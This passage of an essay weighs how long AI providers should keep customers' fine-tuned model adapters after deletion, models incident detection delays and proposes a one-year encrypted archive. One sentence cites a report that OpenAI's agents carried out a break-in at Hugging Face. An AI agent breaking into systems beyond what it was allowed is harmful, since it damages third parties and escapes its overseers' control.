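| Delete everything | Zero data retention | Perhaps an invoice |
| Keep a manifest only | Sidhu and colleagues' guidelines on logging each fine-tuning | Proof of which version ran, and when |
| Freeze the model after a report or safety flag | US preservation requests | No model, because the lender deleted it in May |
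| Keep every adapter for a fixed window | Reserve samples of medicines | The model, if the window is at least 184 days |
| Keep some adapters for longer | Ezell and colleagues' advice on logs | The model, if debt advice counts as risky |
| Keep everything for years | Anthropic's preservation of its own models | The model, the training file and the conversations |

Deleting every fine-tuned model protects customers best. Nobody can steal a deleted model or demand it in court, and a customer that accidentally trained on confidential material can undo the mistake. Most fine-tuned models probably do routine work and never hurt anyone, so investigators would lose very little if they were deleted.

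A manifest contains hardly any personal data and can be useful beyond the original case. If investigators find a fault in one model, the provider can search its manifests for other models built from the same base model or training file and warn the customers still running them.

Preserving a model only after someone reports harm or software flags a problem avoids keeping copies from customers who are under no suspicion. Some providers already treat conversations this way. In 2025, Ezell and colleagues noted that Anthropic stored prompts and outputs for 30 days by default, but for up to two years when it detected a violation of its policies. However, this approach fails if the customer deletes the model before the report or flag arrives. Software also often misses problems. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3%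 of incidents. The share reported by people would probably be higher for politely worded bad advice.

With a fixed retention period, nobody has to guess which models will matter, and a customer that suspects trouble gains nothing by deleting its model quickly. Nobody seems to have proposed this for customers' adapters. The nearest proposal, from Ezell and colleagues, is a fixed period for logs that companies could extend during an investigation.

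Keeping some models longer lets providers focus on those that could do the most harm. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer for agents that can spend users' money or that handle weapon-related content. Anthropic's 30-day rule of June 2026 similarly covered only the company's most capable models. A provider always knows which base model a customer used, but it may have to guess what the customer used it for. The riskiest uses also tend to involve the most sensitive data, as in the hospital.

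The argument for keeping everything for years is that some harms take years to surface. A borrower may learn of a damaged credit record only when a bank refuses her a mortgage two years later. But this policy exposes the most people to leaks and lawsuits, and a law requiring it would be the most likely to fail in the EU's Court of Justice.

### How much a window covers

The right length for a fixed window depends on how long problems stay hidden after the customer deletes the model. The simplest assumption is an exponential distribution, in which a hidden problem is equally likely to surface on any given day, however long it has been hidden already. If the average delay is μ days, the share of incidents that a window of W days covers is

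P(delay ≤ W) = 1 − e^(−W/μ)

| Assumed average delay | 30-day window | 90-day | 180-day | 365-day | 730-day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 63% | 95% | 99.8% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 90 days | 28% | 63% | 86% | 98% | Nearly 100% |
| 183 days | 15% | 39% | 63% | 86% | 98% |
| 365 days | 8% | 22% | 39% | 63% | 86% |

With a 90-day average, extending the window from six months to a year covers another 12% of incidents, and a second year adds less than 2%. With a 365-day average, a one-year window misses more than a third of incidents.

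These figures are slightly too high because they leave out the time a request takes to reach the provider. The regulator has to ask the lender, which has to ask the provider. If that takes 30 days, a 180-day window works like a 150-day one, and its coverage at a 90-day average falls from 86% to 81%.

The 90-day average is only an assumption. No public source seems to measure how long AI incidents go undetected. Better data may come from incident reports, since the reporting form that Sidhu and colleagues propose and the European Commission's form both have separate entries for when an incident began and when somebody detected it.

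A single case is a poor guide to how long copies should be kept. Arnold and Llerena recount that on 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed a break-in, and that five days later OpenAI revealed its agents had carried it out. But Hugging Face is a technology company that detected the attack itself, whereas a borrower who gets bad but plausible advice from a model has no reason to suspect anything until the fees arrive.

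Data breaches are the best-measured comparison. According to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), which covers IBM's annual study, organisations took an average of 183 days to identify a breach and another 64 to contain it. The Washington State Office of the Attorney General, which publishes similar data, counts identification time from when a breach starts to when the affected organisation discovers it.

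*M-Trends 2026*, from Google's security consultancy Mandiant, reports much shorter delays (Kutscher, 2026). The median was 14 days for intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, but 122 days for espionage and for cases involving North Korean IT workers. Some intruders stayed for nearly 400 days. By then, companies that kept logs for the usual 90 days could no longer tell how the intruders had got in, so Kutscher recommends keeping logs for much longer.

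The two sources cover different breaches, and a few very long delays affect an average more than a median. Even so, Mandiant's figures don't fit a single exponential distribution. In such a distribution, the average is about 1.44 times the median, so a 14-day median would imply a 20-day average and make a 400-day intrusion almost impossible. Discovery delays are more likely a mixture of many short ones and some very long ones.

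This mixture is a serious problem for a model archive because a saved copy matters only for faults that nobody found while the model was running. Suppose half of all faults take an average of 20 days to surface and the other half take an average of 176, the figure implied by a 122-day median. If a faulty model runs for 60 days, people will find about 95% of the quick faults before the customer deletes it, but only 29% of the slow ones. Slow faults make up 93% of those still hidden at deletion. A 180-day window covers 66% of all the hidden faults, and a 365-day window covers 88%. Putting the overall average of 98 days into the simple formula would give 84% and 98% instead.

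This is a fairly good reason to prefer a year to six months. But every extra day also gives thieves and litigants another chance to get the model. Let λ be the share of deleted models that turn out to have caused hidden harm, B the value of having a copy when one does, and c the daily cost of keeping a copy, including the risk to privacy. A window of W days has a net benefit of

λB(1 − e^(−W/μ)) − cW

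which is greatest when

W = μ ln(λB / cμ)

Suppose that μ is 90 days, λ is 1 in 10,000 and B is $100,000 (all invented). If the only cost were storage, at ten cents a year, the best window would be about 540 days. If the risk of a leak raised the cost to one cent a day, the best window would fall to 217 days. Above about 11 cents a day, the provider should delete the model immediately. Nobody can price privacy this precisely, but a model trained on psychiatric notes should clearly have a shorter window than one trained on product descriptions.

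### What should freeze a copy

A provider with a fixed retention period still needs a rule for when to suspend deletion. The legal definitions of an incident are a poor choice for that rule, because the EU's "serious incident" and California's "critical safety incident" would probably both exclude default fees.

The AI Incident Database uses a broader definition, which Sidhu and colleagues quote as "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment". This suits a freeze much better because it requires only an allegation, which is all anyone has on the first day. It also includes near misses, such as a nurse noticing, before the patient takes the drug, that a discharge letter has left out an allergy.

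The threshold for freezing a copy can be low because a freeze reveals nothing to anyone, but the threshold for opening the copy should be much higher. A rival or an angry former employee could still file false complaints to keep a company's model in storage, so a freeze should expire unless a regulator or court renews it.

### Would customers take more care, or leave?

An archive might deter misuse by making it easier to prove. The chance that a careless or dishonest customer pays a penalty is roughly

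P(penalty) = P(somebody complains) × P(investigators prove the cause)

A saved copy raises only the second factor, the chance of proof. To use invented figures again, if people complain about 20% of harmful models and a copy raises the chance of proof from 30% to 80%, the chance of a penalty rises from 6% to 16%. That might persuade a lender's lawyers to insist on better testing, but it would do nothing about harms that nobody notices. Crash recorders seem to have made company drivers more careful, but nobody has tested whether saved models do the same for AI customers.

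Customers with bad intentions can avoid the archive by fine-tuning an open-weight model on rented computers, where nobody screens the training data or watches for abuse. Nobody seems to have measured how many would. The customers most likely to leave are probably those planning misuse and those with the most to keep secret, such as law firms. The lender would probably stay, since it bought a hosted service to avoid running its own servers.

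An archive would therefore mainly hold the models of ordinary companies, some of them careless. It would still be useful, because careless mistakes are probably more common than deliberate abuse, but providers shouldn't present it as much of a defence against criminals. If it drove criminals away, they would also escape the screening and monitoring that providers already do.

Downloading weights weakens the scheme in a similar way, because the provider can't tell when the customer stops using the model. A retention period that starts on the download date could end while the model is still in use. For downloadable models, keeping a hash for many years is probably better value than keeping an adapter for one year, because investigators can use the hash to recognise an unaltered copy on the customer's computers.

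### Why providers may prefer to delete

Providers have their own reasons to avoid keeping evidence. Michael Celone and colleagues argue that when a company investigates the root cause of an incident, it creates evidence that plaintiffs can use against it, so companies investigate and record less than safety requires (abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog, *Celone et al. on Architecting Candor*, 2026).

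In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) gives the same explanation for why companies have shared so little with the AI Incident Database, which he founded. He points to a March 2026 verdict holding Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits pending. McGregor is also one of Celone's co-authors, so the two arguments aren't independent. Neither the abstract nor the post measures how much companies hold back.

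An adapter is less damaging than an internal memo that admits fault, because the provider saves it automatically before anyone knows of a problem. Celone and colleagues similarly propose separating automatic factual records from investigations that lawyers lead, and deciding in advance which signal moves a case from one to the other.

But an archive, unlike a memo, could expose the provider to blame for faults it never looked for. Suppose the borrowers' lawyers learn that 40 other lenders' models in the archive make the same false promise about late fees. They would ask why the provider never tested those models, a question it would not face if it had deleted everything. It is unclear whether courts would expect a company to look for faults in models it merely stores.

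A copy can also help a provider by showing that its base model did not cause the incident. But a provider that could choose which copies to keep after seeing the results would keep the ones that helped it and delete the rest, so the rule has to specify what the provider keeps before anyone knows whom the evidence favours.

The EU's Product Liability Directive changes these incentives only partly. It treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. According to Legal Theory Blog, courts may presume that a product was defective if the defendant disobeys an order to disclose relevant evidence. The order covers evidence at the defendant's disposal, so the presumption is mainly a risk for a company that has a copy and refuses to produce it, not one that deleted the model months earlier. The directive covers injury but not purely financial loss, so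 the hospital patient's family could use it if he was harmed, but the lender's borrowers could not.

A legal duty to keep copies would change the incentives more. A provider without the file would have broken the law, and competitors could no longer attract customers by promising to delete sooner. But the duty would not apply to companies that run open models themselves. McGregor also expects governments to find it politically easier to start with security incidents than with harms that increase companies' liability. A retention duty limited to security incidents would not cover the lender.

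The alternative is to reward providers for keeping evidence. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes an approach that gives companies immunity from liability in exchange for measures such as outside audits and transparency. Celone and colleagues want legislation to protect companies from liability connected with reporting incidents. Full immunity would be bad for the borrowers, who would have nobody to sue even with good evidence. A narrower protection would work better. Legislators could provide that keeping a copy doesn't by itself create a duty to test it, while leaving the copy available as evidence.

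Haykel also discusses no-fault compensation, in which victims receive money without proving who was to blame. Borrowers would be paid quickly and would need to show only what the assistant told them. But there would be little reason to find the cause, so other lenders' assistants could keep making the same mistake.

### A middle design

A reasonable compromise would keep a record of every model and a copy of most of them, but very little else.

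| Item | When the provider keeps it | When the provider destroys it |
|---|---|---|
| Manifest | Always | Six years after the customer deletes the model |
| Every adapter the customer deployed, with its system prompts | By default, encrypted | 365 days after deletion |
| Base model and serving software | While any saved adapter needs them | With the last of those adapters |
| Training file and logs | Only if they still exist when a freeze begins | When the freeze ends |

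**Exceptions.** For models trained on health data or legally privileged material, the provider keeps only the manifest unless the customer asks it to keep more. Customers must claim this exception before training starts, because those who suspected a problem would otherwise claim it when they deleted the model. The provider should also check each claim. Ezell and colleagues suggest that strict eligibility rules for zero data retention could reduce misuse, and the same probably applies here. A customer that discovers confidential material in its training file can ask an independent trustee to approve early destruction if nobody has complained about the model.

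The customer, a regulator, a court or anyone who submits a specific written complaint of harm can freeze deletion of the stored copy for 90 days. The provider must freeze deletion if its software flags serious misuse. Only a regulator or court can renew the freeze.

The provider, the customer and the trustee each hold part of the key to the retained copy, and opening it requires the customer's consent or a court order. Investigators may use the copy to find the cause of the reported harm, estimate how many people it affected and check whether the base model shares the fault. Nobody may use it to train or improve a product. A contract can't stop a court from demanding the copy in an unrelated lawsuit, so these limits would be secure only if legislators put them into law, as they did for cockpit recordings in the United States.

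The customer learns about the archive before uploading anything, hears of any freeze within a week, and gets 14 days' warning before anyone opens the copy. A court can delay the warning if the customer might destroy other evidence.

On day 365 the provider deletes the file, and all three holders destroy their shares of the key. Once a year an outside auditor picks 300 expired models at random and looks for surviving files or keys. If none turn up, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of expired copies remain in the archive, though the provider could have hidden copies elsewhere. The auditor also publishes how many models the archive holds and how many the provider has frozen, opened and destroyed. To check that old copies still work, the provider stores some harmless test adapters and restores a few every quarter.

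### The lender and the hospital under this design

The lender deletes its assistant on 1 May, and the first complaint arrives 184 days later, with about half the retention period left. The regulator freezes the copy, gets a court order and has an independent examiner do the comparison runs. If the lender's system prompts passed through the provider's service, the examiner has those too. The lender still has to supply its documents, and probably the original transcripts if it has deleted the training file.

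The lender could object that its negotiating methods stay on another company's servers for a year after it asked to have them removed. Privacy groups would add that the borrowers in the transcripts never agreed to that. The borrower who learns of her damaged credit record two years later would find only a manifest, and would probably want a longer retention period. The provider would complain about paying for a trustee and an auditor, mostly to help people who aren't its customers.

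In the European Union, the provider would normally hold the copy on the lender's instructions, so a manager who wanted to hide the false promise could order it deleted before anyone complained. Without a new law, the design would work there mainly when the customer had no reason to delete the copy.

The hospital's model falls under the exception for health data, so the provider keeps only the manifest after 30 June. The former patient's erasure request on 10 September therefore causes no dispute over the adapter, but the model also can't be tested when the family complains on 20 October, only 112 days after 30 June. The hospital's medical records should still contain both the man's notes and his discharge letter. They could show that the notes mentioned penicillin and the letter didn't, which may be enough for compensation, but not whether the fine-tuning, the prompt or the base model caused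 the omission, or how many other letters have the same fault.

The family could reasonably object that the design keeps the model that gave bad advice about fees and loses the one that could have killed someone. The hospital could reduce this problem by removing identifying details from the notes before training. If a regulator accepted that the adapter was anonymous, the provider could keep it for the full year, and the former patient would have much less reason to want it destroyed.
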